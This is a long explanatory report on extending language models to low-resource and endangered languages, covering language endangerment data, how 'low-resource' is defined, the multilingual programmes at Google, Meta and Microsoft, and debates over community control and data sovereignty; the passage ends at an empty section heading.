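# Extending language models to more languages: benefits and risks for language preservation and communication between communities

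## Languages, language loss and language models

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. This lets it write, answer questions and translate. Companies, governments and language communities are extending these models and related translation systems to hundreds of languages that have had little computer support. Many of these languages are losing speakers. People disagree about whether the software will help the languages survive, help their speakers talk with outsiders, or do damage. They disagree partly because they have different languages in mind.

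### How many languages there are, and how many are endangered

Ethnologue, SIL Global's catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. Other counts differ, partly because no clear line separates a dialect from a language. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) explains that "living" languages include those that nobody speaks as a first language any more, as long as a community still identifies with them. Most languages have few speakers. The Yale linguist Claire Bowern said in Reuters' *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages* (2026) that 90 per cent of people speak 10 per cent of the languages.

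Of the 7,159 languages in Ethnologue's data, 3,193 (44 per cent) are endangered, according to Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026). A further 49 per cent are stable, and 7 per cent are institutional, meaning that governments, schools and the media use them.

Whether a language is endangered depends on intergenerational transmission, the passing of a language from parents and elders to children through daily use, and not simply on how many people speak it. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Neko and Mato, two Papuan languages that have only hundreds of speakers in one or a few villages, yet linguists do not class them as endangered. Domari has more than a quarter of a million speakers but is endangered because adults are not reliably passing it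 on. Size still matters on average, and the number of first-language speakers was the strongest single predictor of endangerment in the study's data.

Once children stop learning a language, its future can be predicted partly from demographic data. Bromham and colleagues used the number of first-language speakers, the generations that still speak the language and the age structure of the population to estimate when the last speakers would die. They predict that, without intervention, the rate of loss will at least triple within 40 years and at least 1,500 languages will no longer be spoken by the end of the century. This estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that every language children now learn normally will continue to be passed on. About a third of those 1,500 languages have little or no documentation. Preservation can mean recording a language or keeping it in use,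 and a record does not by itself produce new speakers.

### Why languages disappear

A language can die out because others kill its speakers, but more often the speakers switch to another language. In language shift, a community moves from its own language to a more dominant one over years or generations. This often happens over three generations: grandparents speak the old language to each other, their children understand it but answer in the dominant one, and the grandchildren know only the dominant one.

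States have often forced people to give up their languages. Reuters lists England's crackdown on Irish, Spain's bans on Indigenous languages in the Americas and Japan's suppression of Korean. The pattern is older than European colonialism. According to the Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026), researchers writing in *Science* estimated that people spoke tens of thousands of languages at some point between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, and that the number fell steeply as large states and empires spread. No direct records exist for most of that period, so the researchers inferred the numbers from population estimates and the size of hunter-gatherer groups. The overall trend is therefore more certain than any single figure.

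The best global evidence on present-day causes of language loss again comes from Bromham and colleagues, who compared 6,511 spoken languages on 51 measures, from climate to education policy. Most notably, they found that languages are more endangered where roads are denser and where people spend more years in school.

Roads probably matter because they connect remote villages to towns, and so to the languages of trade and government. Villagers leave for work and outsiders move in. In the study's interpretation, schools matter because most teach in the national language and some discourage any other. Having a law in favour of minority-language teaching was not associated with lower endangerment, perhaps because practice varies so much under the same law. For instance, China's 1984 law on regional autonomy promotes both regional languages and Mandarin, but some localities lack materials in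 the regional language, and others put Mandarin first.

Contact between languages does not by itself seem to endanger them. Languages that border many others were less endangered than average, which fits the common observation that people can learn a second language and keep their first. Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages* likewise states that bilingualism alone is not enough to cause language shift.

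The effect of economic pressure on language loss is less clear. People do give up a language to work in factories or on building sites, where the dominant language matters most. But *Language endangerment* (2023), an article on the statistics of language loss, reports no evidence that languages are more endangered in countries with lower national income, after accounting for which languages are neighbours or related.

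These are correlations, and Bromham and colleagues' best model accounts for only 34 per cent of the variation. Their schooling figures are national averages. Global data sets do not include massacres or the punishment of children for speaking their parents' language, though these may explain much of the present pattern of language loss.

### Three situations under one label

Computer scientists usually sort languages by another standard, the digital resources available for them. In the narrow sense, a low-resource language has little digital text, speech or software for training and testing systems. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers on language technology and found the label, or a near-synonym, applied to 1,073 languages, with between a few hundred and more than a billion speakers each. In *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*,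 Hämäläinen (2021) found researchers applying the label even to Chinese, Arabic and Japanese.

At least three quite different situations end up under this one label.

When an endangered language has few speakers, few people can write new text in it or check what a machine produces, and the most fluent are often elders with the least access to computers. Searching the web more thoroughly will not help much if text in the language was never put online. Numma-guhooni, in Kenya, is one such endangered language, and it shows no sign of digital support.

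A language with little digital text may still have millions of speakers, and children may be learning it as a matter of course. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers and Amharic about 35 million. Yet Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically compiled table, gives Gujarati 0.0127 per cent of the pages in a large 2026 copy of the web, or roughly one page in 8,000, and Amharic about one in 22,000. *TokEval* (2026) describes a training mix of English and 30 other languages, with the others weighted by how much text a large web collection holds. The mix had 266 times as much Russian as Tamil, although the sampling exaggerated Russian's lead. Hämäläinen is unsympathetic to complaints about scarce data for languages of this size, since the speakers are there and somebody could collect the data. That is a fair point, but the work also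 takes computers and trained researchers. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, quote a 2020 paper by Yimam and colleagues that describes Amharic as short of both.

Some small languages have strong public support. Welsh has far fewer speakers than Gujarati and only modest collections of text, but the government has paid for its digital tools. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages, including extinct ones, from 0 to 100 based on the data, models, test sets, grammars and dictionaries that exist for them. Almost three-quarters scored below 10. Welsh and Basque scored far higher than their numbers of speakers would suggest, which Massoud and Ahmadi attribute to dedicated work by institutions and communities.

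An endangered language can have better digital support than a more secure one. Nigatu and colleagues compare Cherokee with Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland. Cherokee is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers among some 300,000 Cherokee people, but it has better digital support than Kalaallisut, which has about 50,000 speakers and state support.

After reading 150 papers that use the term, Nigatu and colleagues concluded that "low-resource" can refer to a language's political and economic standing, the people and devices available, the data and tools that exist, or how much say the speakers have in what gets built. Fixing one of these shortages may not help with another. New text collections would help Amharic a good deal but would not produce a generation of children who speak Numma-guhooni. Sometimes a shortage even results from how data is classified. Malay, with some 250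 million speakers on a broad count, scores only 24 in *ABAQUS* because researchers record most of the relevant data under Indonesian, its very close relative.

*Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) also objects to the grammar of "low-resource", which makes it sound like a permanent trait of a language, such as having tones or complicated verbs. Lacking resources is a condition, and Welsh is evidence that money and policy can change it.

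### What a language model is, and what it learns from

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each piece of text (a word or part of one) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the predictions are good enough for the model to write text by picking a probable piece, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Translation works the same way. After a Welsh sentence and a request for an English translation, the most probable continuation is the English version, provided the model was trained on enough Welsh to connect it with English.

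How well a language model handles a language depends heavily on whether its training text includes that language and on how good that text is. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) notes that text in low-resource languages is scarce, and that much of it represents the language and its society poorly.

Most of the text used to train language models comes from the web. Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages on a huge scale and gives the copies away, lists training collections that Google, Meta and others have built from its data. It regards English as over-represented in its data and has invited speakers of other languages to help correct this. Estimates of how much of the web is in English depend on the method of counting. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August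 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that about 20 per cent of web pages are in English, using a measure that gives more weight to sites with versions in several languages.

The share of English in the models is higher than either figure. Developers seldom publish the mix of languages they train on, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it from the models' output. They had each of several openly available models write 100,000 passages without a prompt, then identified the language of each passage. Without a prompt, a model should produce languages in roughly the same proportions as its training data.

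| Text | English | All languages outside the web's ten commonest |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 7.5% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for small languages. By this estimate, thousands of languages together made up 1 or 2 per cent of the training data for three of the four models, compared with 15 per cent of the web sample. The imbalance of the web therefore explains only part of their small share, and developers' choices about which data to keep explain the rest. Takase and Honda tested their method on Llama 2, an older Meta model with a published breakdown, and got a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order of languages. This is good evidence for the order but weaker evidence for the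 exact percentages. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have a different mix.

A language can be listed as supported by a model even if it makes up only a small share of the text. Massoud and Ahmadi report a 2026 translation system that covers 1,681 languages. Only 210 languages appear in any of the nine sets of standard tests they examined, so those tests cannot confirm that coverage for most of the system's languages.

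### What has to exist before any model

Most languages face obstacles well before model training begins. In *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, Pava, Mullaney and colleagues (2026) estimate that over 6,000 of the world's more than 7,000 living languages lack support across mainstream devices, operating systems, browsers and applications. Mullaney directs SILICON, a Stanford initiative on including languages in digital media.

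Using a written language on a computer has mundane requirements. Every character in the writing system needs a number in Unicode, the international standard that lets one device store and send text that another can display. Someone has to design a readable font and a keyboard layout, and software needs the local conventions for dates, numbers and plurals. A settled spelling helps, because a computer treats a word spelled three ways as three rarer words. A language can lack these basics even if it has plenty of data. Mongolian, for example, has sizeable collections of text, but the encoding of its script is still incomplete or inconsistent. Some communities may prefer not to write their language, and researchers are developing tools that work directly from speech.

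Pava and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people who cannot type their language produce little digital text in it, and without that text nobody can build the tools that would make typing it worthwhile. They think digital exclusion now also contributes to language loss by pushing bilingual people towards the dominant language whenever they write. This is plausible, but the global evidence on endangerment cannot confirm it or rule it out, because none of the 51 measures that Bromham and colleagues used concerns digital support.

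Supporters of extending language models to more languages hope it will help preserve threatened languages, as records or in daily use, and make communication easier between communities that do not share a language. Critics fear that errors and weak safeguards may harm the people who rely on the systems, that models may misrepresent a language and its speakers, and that communities may come to depend on outside developers to use their own language.

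## The case for covering as many languages as possible

Most of the people who argue for the widest possible coverage are also building it. Teams at Meta, Google and Microsoft, along with some academic researchers, want language models and translation systems to cover every language they can, including small and endangered ones. They give five main reasons, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

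### How the programmes grew

In early 2022, widely available translation systems covered 100 to 130 languages, and the selection favoured European ones. Google Translate offered Frisian, Maltese, Icelandic and Corsican, each with fewer than a million native speakers, but not Bhojpuri, with about 51 million, or Oromo, with about 24 million. Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, which presented Google's experimental models for over 1,000 languages. The team prepared only 30 languages for Google Translate, and 24 met the company's standard for release.

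Two months later, Meta released a translation model for 202 languages. In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) put the needs of underserved communities first among their guiding principles. They began by interviewing 44 speakers of 36 low-resource languages.

In November 2022 Google announced its 1,000 Languages Initiative, a commitment to build an AI model for the 1,000 most spoken languages. The company expected the work to take many years (Dean, 2022, *3 ways AI is scaling helpful technologies worldwide*). Google had already developed a multilingual speech model, which *Universal Speech Model (USM)* (Zhang and Qin, 2023) called "a critical first step" towards that goal. In June 2024 Google Translate added 110 languages. *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate* (Caswell, 2024) put their speakers at more than 614 million, about 8 per cent of the world's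 population. In *AI for everyone in every language*, Google's latest statement of its aim, Manyika (2026) goes beyond translating text and promises models that understand living languages "exactly as they are expressed".

Google Research's *More languages. Fewer barriers* counts about 1,300 languages with at least 100,000 speakers, so covering only the 1,000 most spoken languages would leave out those spoken in only a few villages. Google Research hopes to add "ideally thousands more".

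Meta has already built systems that cover more than 1,000 languages. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) presented a system that turns speech into text in more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no such system had covered before. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) then presented a translation system for 1,600 languages in *Omnilingual MT*. They credit Google with showing early on that covering 1,000 languages was feasible, but say that those efforts "did not evolve into sustained work". This judgement applies to Google's research models, since its public product kept adding languages.

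Microsoft focuses more on adapting existing models, one language at a time. Its *Giving every language a voice* describes a repeatable procedure for adding a low-resource language to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and change. The company's projects include Māori, Chichewa, Swahili and, with the Government of Nunavut in northern Canada, Inuktitut. A separate programme, LINGUA, funds data sets in under-represented European languages.

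### A missing language shuts its speakers out

The first argument is that AI is spreading into health care, education, work and government, and people can use it only in a language it handles. Developers who leave a language out exclude those who speak no other and put its other speakers at a disadvantage. Juan Lavista Ferres, who directs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, says that AI gives people great power but "they shouldn't need to learn another language to use it".

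Some of the most concrete examples come from Africa. A Tigrinya speaker told Costa-jussà and colleagues that less than 20 per cent of Ethiopia has internet access, and that poor translation keeps even people with access from using much of the web. The speaker also called language an entrenched barrier to education and employment. Another interviewee recalled that during the COVID-19 pandemic, older people in places without trustworthy institutions depended on younger relatives for translated health advice. Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigeria already use Meta's speech system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics.

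The argument works only if essential services are moving into AI and many people don't know a second language well enough to use them there. The second condition is clearly true for many speakers of a language the size of Bhojpuri or Oromo, but less true for an endangered language whose younger speakers already use the dominant language every day. Leaving out their language slights these younger speakers and perhaps adds pressure to use it less, but it does not keep them from seeing a doctor.

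Microsoft researchers also found significantly lower use of AI in countries where low-resource languages predominate, and they regard language as an independent cause. Many of those countries also lack enough electricity, internet connections and digital skills, which Microsoft calls the foundations of AI use. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of language from the effects of these shortages.

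### Leaving a language out also does harm

Many researchers avoid small languages because they fear doing damage, for instance by taking a community's recordings and giving nothing back. Keren and colleagues take that fear seriously but do not think it justifies avoiding these languages. In their view, "Not building ASR for long-tail languages is itself a decision." ASR is automatic speech recognition, and long-tail languages are the thousands with little data.

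Some supporters of broad coverage, including Pava and colleagues, think that weak digital support speeds up language shift. Most languages lack dictation, search and subtitles, and these supporters think speakers, especially younger ones, may turn to a dominant language that has them. If so, a developer who holds back out of caution still contributes to the shift, and would do better to work with speakers on terms they accept.

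More than half of the speakers whom Costa-jussà and colleagues interviewed also feared that their languages would become endangered without a sustained effort to use them. Several thought translation could help. An Igbo speaker said that better tools would let more people write about their culture in Igbo, on Wikipedia for example. Another interviewee expected that local institutions would find it harder to ignore a language that was visible online, and that they might spend more on teaching it. The interviewees were not typical speakers, however, since most were immigrants in the United States and Europe, and 17 of the 44 worked in technology.

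The case for covering as many languages as possible depends on whether missing digital support speeds up language shift by enough to matter beside schooling, migration and wages. Keren and colleagues cite earlier research for this claim and do not test it themselves. Their interviewees disagreed about the cause of language shift. Some blamed the amount of video and social media in large languages, and software that made it easier to publish in Igbo or Quechua could help with that. Others blamed the jobs and status that come with English. A translation system does not change how well jobs that use English pay, although it might let some people do without English.

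### Languages in one model help each other

The third argument is that adding a language to a shared model costs less than building a separate system for it. Most small languages have too little text to train a system of their own. But languages share words, grammar and subject matter, so a model trained on many of them can use what it learned from one when it handles another. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and it reduces the amount of data needed from each new language.

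For Google's experimental translation system, Bapna and colleagues had parallel text, the same sentences in two languages, for only about 100 languages. For 1,000 more, they had only text in the language itself. The model learned to translate these as well, and its translations of most of them improved as the team added text from similar languages. Caswell says Google's later model also learned closely related languages more efficiently, such as Awadhi and Marwadi, which are close to Hindi, and the French creoles of Mauritius and the Seychelles.

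Costa-jussà and colleagues at Meta trained separate two-language systems for 11 low-resource languages and compared them with a shared model that had the same data for those languages. The shared model was better at translating all 11 into English. When translating from English, it was better for nine and slightly worse for Gujarati and Pashto.

Adapting a finished model to a single language can take far less computing than building a multilingual one. The No Language Left Behind team reports that its whole project, including experiments, used about 650,000 GPU hours. Keren and colleagues later adapted the smallest version of their finished speech model to a single language in one hour on 32 GPUs, roughly 1/20,000 as much computing. The comparison is rough because speech recognition and translation are different tasks.

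For the argument to hold across thousands of languages, a new language must have enough in common with those already in the model, and adding it must not make the model worse at the others. Researchers call that loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. Alastruey and colleagues say that No Language Left Behind showed it can be overcome, at least for up to 200 languages. Transfer from other languages does less to reduce the human work of adding a new one. Bapna and colleagues limited their release to 30 candidate languages because each needed thorough checks and conversations with its speakers.

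### Fluent speakers are dying

Waiting ten years for better technology may leave that technology with less to learn from, because the oldest and most fluent speakers of an endangered language may die before anyone records them. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, compare the death of a language to the loss of a library, with its stories, oral histories and scientific knowledge. They think language models could help document and share some of that material.

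Meta's experience shows that collecting speech data is already hard. Keren and colleagues set out to commission ten hours of speech from ten native speakers in each of roughly 350 to 400 languages, but for some languages they could not find suitable speakers in time. Native speakers often lived in rural areas with little access to computers, or were less comfortable writing their language than speaking it. Typists transcribed some recordings on the spot. For others, somebody digitised handwritten notes later, and each step left more room for error. The team also points to folktales and speeches that archives hold as raw audio. Few people can search these recordings now, and speech recognition could make them easier to search. Transcripts are easier to correct while someone who speaks the language is available to check them.

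In Ghana, Google's Waxal project helps university teams record and transcribe Akan, Ikposo, Ewe, Dagbani and Dagare. Google Research says the published data will help "keep these languages alive for generations to come", which suggests that people will continue to use them. On the same page, Delphina Darko, a master's student at the University of Ghana, makes the more modest claim that people in future "will be able to know that these languages exist", which a record of the languages can certainly achieve.

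The claim that time is short is beyond dispute for recording languages but weaker for building models, because a well-transcribed recording can still be used to train a better model in 2046. The claim supports building models urgently mainly where the model brings in the money for the recordings, as it did at Meta.

### Few communities can pay for the work

A community of a few thousand people cannot buy 650,000 hours of computing, and it has few other sources of help. Keren and colleagues explain that researchers tend to avoid small languages because collecting the data is expensive, yields a small data set and barely changes scores on the standard tests used to compare systems. Large companies can afford the work, and if they release the results openly, communities can adapt them affordably. Supporters conclude that companies should build models for as many languages as possible and give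 them away.

Meta has published the No Language Left Behind models, data and code, including smaller models that need less equipment. Its speech models are licensed for anyone to use and change, even commercially, as The Decoder's *Meta's Omnilingual ASR brings speech recognition to 1,600 languages* reports. The smallest runs on low-power devices. If speakers of a language that Meta left out supply a few recordings with transcripts, the system will attempt the language without further training. Meta says this method could in theory extend the system to more than 5,400 languages, though less accurately than for languages it was trained on.

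The argument weakens if developers stop releasing their models openly. Alastruey and colleagues list their test data and leaderboard as freely available, but say only that the 1,600-language translation models are built on freely available ones. The argument also depends on communities having people with the skills, equipment and time to adapt the models. Costa-jussà and colleagues concede that open release does not give everyone equal access, because technical barriers remain high for researchers in many parts of the world. They planned toolkits and grants for laboratories with few resources.

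### Supported in name only

However, a language can appear on the list and still get poor service. A Bhojpuri speaker told Costa-jussà and colleagues that correcting a commercial system's translation took longer than translating the sentence by hand. Other interviewees had seen crude or even toxic output in their languages and trusted the systems less as a result. Meta's headline number should also be read with care. Alastruey and colleagues report usable signs of translation from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200, and they count just over 400 that their system understands "sufficiently well".

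Supporters reply that speakers can do more with a weak first version than with nothing. One of Meta's interviewees said she wanted something reasonably usable rather than perfect. Keren and colleagues argue that even modest speech recognition can be "transformative" for a community with hours of recordings that nobody can search. Later developers can also improve a first version by training it further on a small amount of good data, or by letting it look up existing translations of similar sentences while it works.

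The improvement varies widely by language. With less than ten hours of speech, Keren and colleagues cut their smallest model's character error rate in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, from 19 to under 6 per cent. The same method reduced the rate for Eloyi, a Nigerian language, only from 34 to 33 per cent.

The reply is good if someone produces the second version and the first does little damage in the meantime. One way to limit the damage may be to hold some languages back, as Google did in 2022 with six of its 30 candidates. Supporters of wide coverage need not favour releasing every system that runs. Costa-jussà and colleagues themselves call inclusion "an important first step" and say that safe, high-quality translation matters most in the end.

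## The case for communities and countries deciding and building for themselves

Many Indigenous organisations, African research networks and some researchers at the companies involved think it matters who decides whether to build a system, who keeps the data and who profits. They consider this as important as adding missing languages, the main concern of those who support wide coverage. Few of them oppose language technology, and several build it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, released its own speech recognition system in 2021, according to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*. Some governments make a similar case for their countries.

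*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (First Peoples' Cultural Council, Endangered Languages Project and Pine, 2026) describes a dispute over how Meta made and released text-to-speech models for four Indigenous languages of Canada. The Council is a First Nations-run public corporation in British Columbia, and the Project is a non-profit organisation. Meta used recordings scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, a publisher of audio Bibles, apparently against the publisher's terms. It then released the models openly without asking the people whose voices it had used. A count of supported languages would include these four without reflecting how the recordings were obtained or used.

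### Language data and the history of its speakers

*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) sets out this position most fully. The paper, seven of whose 15 authors work at Google, calls language inclusion a laudable goal but insists that "language data is not just data", because nobody can separate it from the history of the people who speak the language. In many former colonies, English or French is still the language of law, government and schooling, even where most people do not speak it. People had fewer chances to produce written and digital text in local languages, which developers now call low-resource. On this account, colonial rule helped cause the shortage of data, and a rich foreign company that collects more without sharing control repeats part of that history.

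Smart and colleagues identify six challenges for developers, three of which concern power. English and a few other languages have more prestige as well as more text, so researchers focus on them. Colonial borders and policies still affect who can use a language in public life. The border between Nigeria and Niger, for example, cut through Hausa-speaking communities. Speakers of endangered languages also need the skills and resources to do preservation work on their own terms, and they may need cheap internet access, fonts and typing tools before they need a chatbot.

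The other three concern what a language is. Many languages blend into neighbouring ones, have rival spellings or exist only in speech, but developers tend to assume that every language has an agreed name, clear boundaries and a standard written form. Developers also pay little attention to culture. Finally, in some Indigenous traditions the meaning of a statement depends on the land and on the speakers' relationship to each other, which a model misses when it learns from patterns of words in text.

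Some of these points have practical consequences. Oshiwambo, a language of northern Namibia and southern Angola, has at least five ways to say goodbye, so software that scores translations against a single reference translation may mark a correct one wrong. The point about land and relationships is harder to act on because, taken strictly, it counts against every language model, including one that a community builds for itself. Smart and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that developers can bridge the gap only by dealing directly with speakers.

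### From consultation to control

A company could follow much of the advice from Smart and colleagues and still make every important decision itself. Most of the paper's twelve recommendations are about learning and listening, such as working with local partners, finding out what technology people want, supporting existing projects, studying who holds power within a community and taking the time to represent the language accurately. Smart and colleagues also propose assessing the effects on a community's linguistic rights before collecting data, and they knew of no case where anyone had done this for language technology.

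Three recommendations require more of developers. They should respect a community's decision about whether it needs a language model, including a decision that it does not. They should transfer the technology to people in the Global South, who would then choose the methods and the people who label the data. They should also settle who owns and controls the data, since open-source data is not the same as community-owned data.

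Pine and the two organisations want community collaborators to own the data and models entirely, and they oppose open release without clear consent from a community language authority. Their opposition to open release conflicts with the case for wide coverage, in which communities benefit from a company's spending through open release. Open release gives everyone the same permission, including people the community would have turned away.

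However, a community that insists on full ownership of its model may have to give up some of the benefit of sharing one with other languages, because a model trained on 1,600 languages cannot belong entirely to each of 1,600 communities. One way around this is to adapt an existing open-weight model and keep the adapted version private.

*Vavanagi* (2026), which presents a community-run platform for the Hula language of Papua New Guinea, cites evidence from the Pacific that community-led documentation can produce larger and better data sets than visiting linguists do. Communities can also keep control while working with a large company. The Tyee (2019) reports that a Māori researcher praised a Microsoft translation project that relied on Māori speakers to supply and check the text.

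### Where the claim to authority comes from

The claim that a people may control data in its language draws on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 13 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to revitalise, use and develop their languages and pass them on. Article 31 adds a right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literature. Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples through their representative bodies and seek their "free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that affect them.

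The Declaration supports a say in language technology more clearly than a veto over it. Article 19 places its duty on states, not companies, and a General Assembly declaration is not a binding treaty. Smart and colleagues say only that the right to develop one's culture "seems to imply" that Indigenous peoples should be involved in collecting data that affects them. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2012) similarly describes a right to participate in decisions that affect their languages. The Declaration also covers only Indigenous peoples, while Smart and colleagues apply their argument to under-served languages across the Global South. Many speakers of those languages would need another basis for their rights.

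The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote the *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) in response to the open-data movement, whose own principles aim to make data easy to find and reuse but don't address who benefits. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under CARE, consent is a right of the people as a whole as well as of each individual. The principles also call for resources to produce data in Indigenous languages and for help in training Indigenous data workers, so a company can't satisfy them just by staying away. The alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls CARE a minimum standard and gives priority to a people's own rules where these exist.

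Māori have some of the most developed rules on data sovereignty, a people's authority over the collection, use and sharing of data about them. *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), from the network Te Mana Raraunga, counts the Māori language as Māori data. It states that Māori shall decide which of this data is open and which is restricted, and that the data should stay in New Zealand whenever possible. The network bases these rights on the UN Declaration and on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who treats data as a living treasure that people should steward rather than own. Stewardship may be stricter than ownership, which would let people sell the data instead of looking after it for later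 generations.

Large companies have begun to discuss these ideas. In September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab convened a meeting in New York on Indigenous data. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the meeting's conclusions call for "data commons", shared arrangements in which communities set the conditions for access to their linguistic and cultural data. The conclusions also call for giving Indigenous peoples real decision-making power from the earliest stages of design.

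### The rush for languages, and the right to refuse

In Africa, people who long wanted technology in their own languages are now wary of the companies offering it. Chenai Chair leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a grassroots network that builds data sets for African languages. In *Linguistic Diversity*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Chair (2026) recalls that people used to laugh African researchers out of the room for discussing AI. Now that linguistic diversity is a "hot topic", she advises people to "Follow the money". She thinks companies are pursuing new markets, sometimes in countries that have yet to refine their data-protection laws. She also worries that favouring some languages over others will worsen political tensions, and that the people who did the early work will be unable to get a visa or afford the flight, and so will miss the meetings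 where others set the rules.

A commercial motive does not make a tool harmful, and companies seeking profit may fund tools that nobody else would. Chair's stronger point is about what the people who supply the data get in return, and whether any of them build the technology. According to Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*, the Hub aims to bring AI in more than 50 languages to a billion Africans by 2030. It wants local ownership, independent African infrastructure and fair pay for contributors, and it would use their data only for purposes they have agreed to.

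Some communities do not want anyone to digitise their language. Smart and colleagues defend their right to refuse, and they criticise the assumption that more technology always means progress. For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), Mager, Mager and colleagues surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas. Some feared that translation systems would reveal ceremonial secrets. Others relied on outsiders not understanding them in private conversation and in assemblies where a community discusses its strategy.

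A community's refusal can cover only certain speech rather than its whole language. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) uses the term "productive non-recognition" for when a community prefers that a system not recognise or record certain speech. Researchers sometimes exclude material on their own initiative. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), a study of the crisis of missing and murdered Indigenous people, left pages in Indigenous languages out of its analysis.

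Chair would record a refusal clearly and accept that the project will not happen. But she also says refusal creates "a vacuum of governance", because other people will keep pushing to digitise the language and nobody has clear authority to settle the matter.

### When a state speaks for a minority

Governments make a similar argument, that the country should decide rather than foreign technology companies. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026) describes broad political support in Norway for models based on Norwegian and Sámi language, history and culture, and built under Norwegian law. India's Press Information Bureau presents the country's language platforms as a way to keep its linguistic heritage in use.

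States can offer much that small communities cannot. According to Brygfjeld (2025), the National Library of Norway had more than 150 people digitising its collections when it received funding for 10 to 12 new posts to provide free language models. A state can also serve languages too small to interest a company. Storyboard18 reports that India's Ministry of Tribal Affairs began its translator, Adi Vaani, with four of 461 tribal languages.

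The national and community versions of this case conflict when a state decides for a minority within its borders. *Oral to Web* (2026) describes a Bangladeshi project that recorded minority languages with the informed consent of speakers recruited from their own communities. But under the heading "data sovereignty", the paper describes a public website run by the government and leaves community control and the right to withdraw data for future phases. Te Mana Raraunga uses the same term to mean that the people themselves decide what is public.

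India and Norway raise the same problem in milder forms. NKTV reports that Adi Vaani uses data from state-run Tribal Research Institutes and that the ministry invites communities to participate through a feedback system, which lets them correct the product only after somebody else has designed it. In Norway, the government's negotiations with copyright holders also cover the Sámi languages, according to NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*. Getting a copyright holder's consent to use a book is different from getting the Sámi people's consent to a model of their language. Pine and the two organisations ask companies how they obtain both kinds of consent. The Sámi AI Lab builds its own applications in pursuit of "Sámi self-determination in the digital age".

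None of this shows that these states have treated their minorities badly, and their programmes may be the only ones with enough money. But a government that appeals to self-determination against Meta or Google should expect its own minorities to make the same appeal against it. The UN Declaration supports that appeal more directly against a state than against a company, because the duty to seek consent falls on the state.

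### Who may speak for a language?

Speakers of the same language often disagree about collecting data in it. Chair has met younger people who want to collect data in their language because it connects them with their families, while elders say "absolutely not". Her team often asks who owns a language and who can give permission, and she admits she does not know. Mager and colleagues also found disagreement over who should own language data. About 29 per cent favoured the community, 21 per cent the speakers who took part and 17 per cent the outside research group.

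Local leaders may not represent everyone in their community. Chair says that a project may need approval from a chief or village headman, and that patriarchal norms sometimes keep women from taking part. A company that gets a leader's approval may still not have heard from the people who would use the system.

Supporters of community control can reply that every people has to make collective decisions despite disagreement, and that disagreement among speakers hardly gives Meta the authority to settle it. Under the UN Declaration, each people chooses its representatives through its own procedures. Chair would involve state-recognised language councils and also ask each community how it normally gives its agreement. Pine and the two organisations want companies to explain how they check that the speakers they work with have a mandate from their community.

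That last reply is correct, but it leaves open which speakers should prevail. Te Mana Raraunga says that collective rights will override individual ones "in some contexts" but does not specify which. The approach should work best for a people with institutions that most members accept. Mager and colleagues note that some communities have no central authority to ask. For a language as large as Gujarati, it is hard to imagine a council that could give or withhold consent for all its speakers, and ordinary privacy and copyright law seems a better way to protect them.

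### When some refuse and others want the tool

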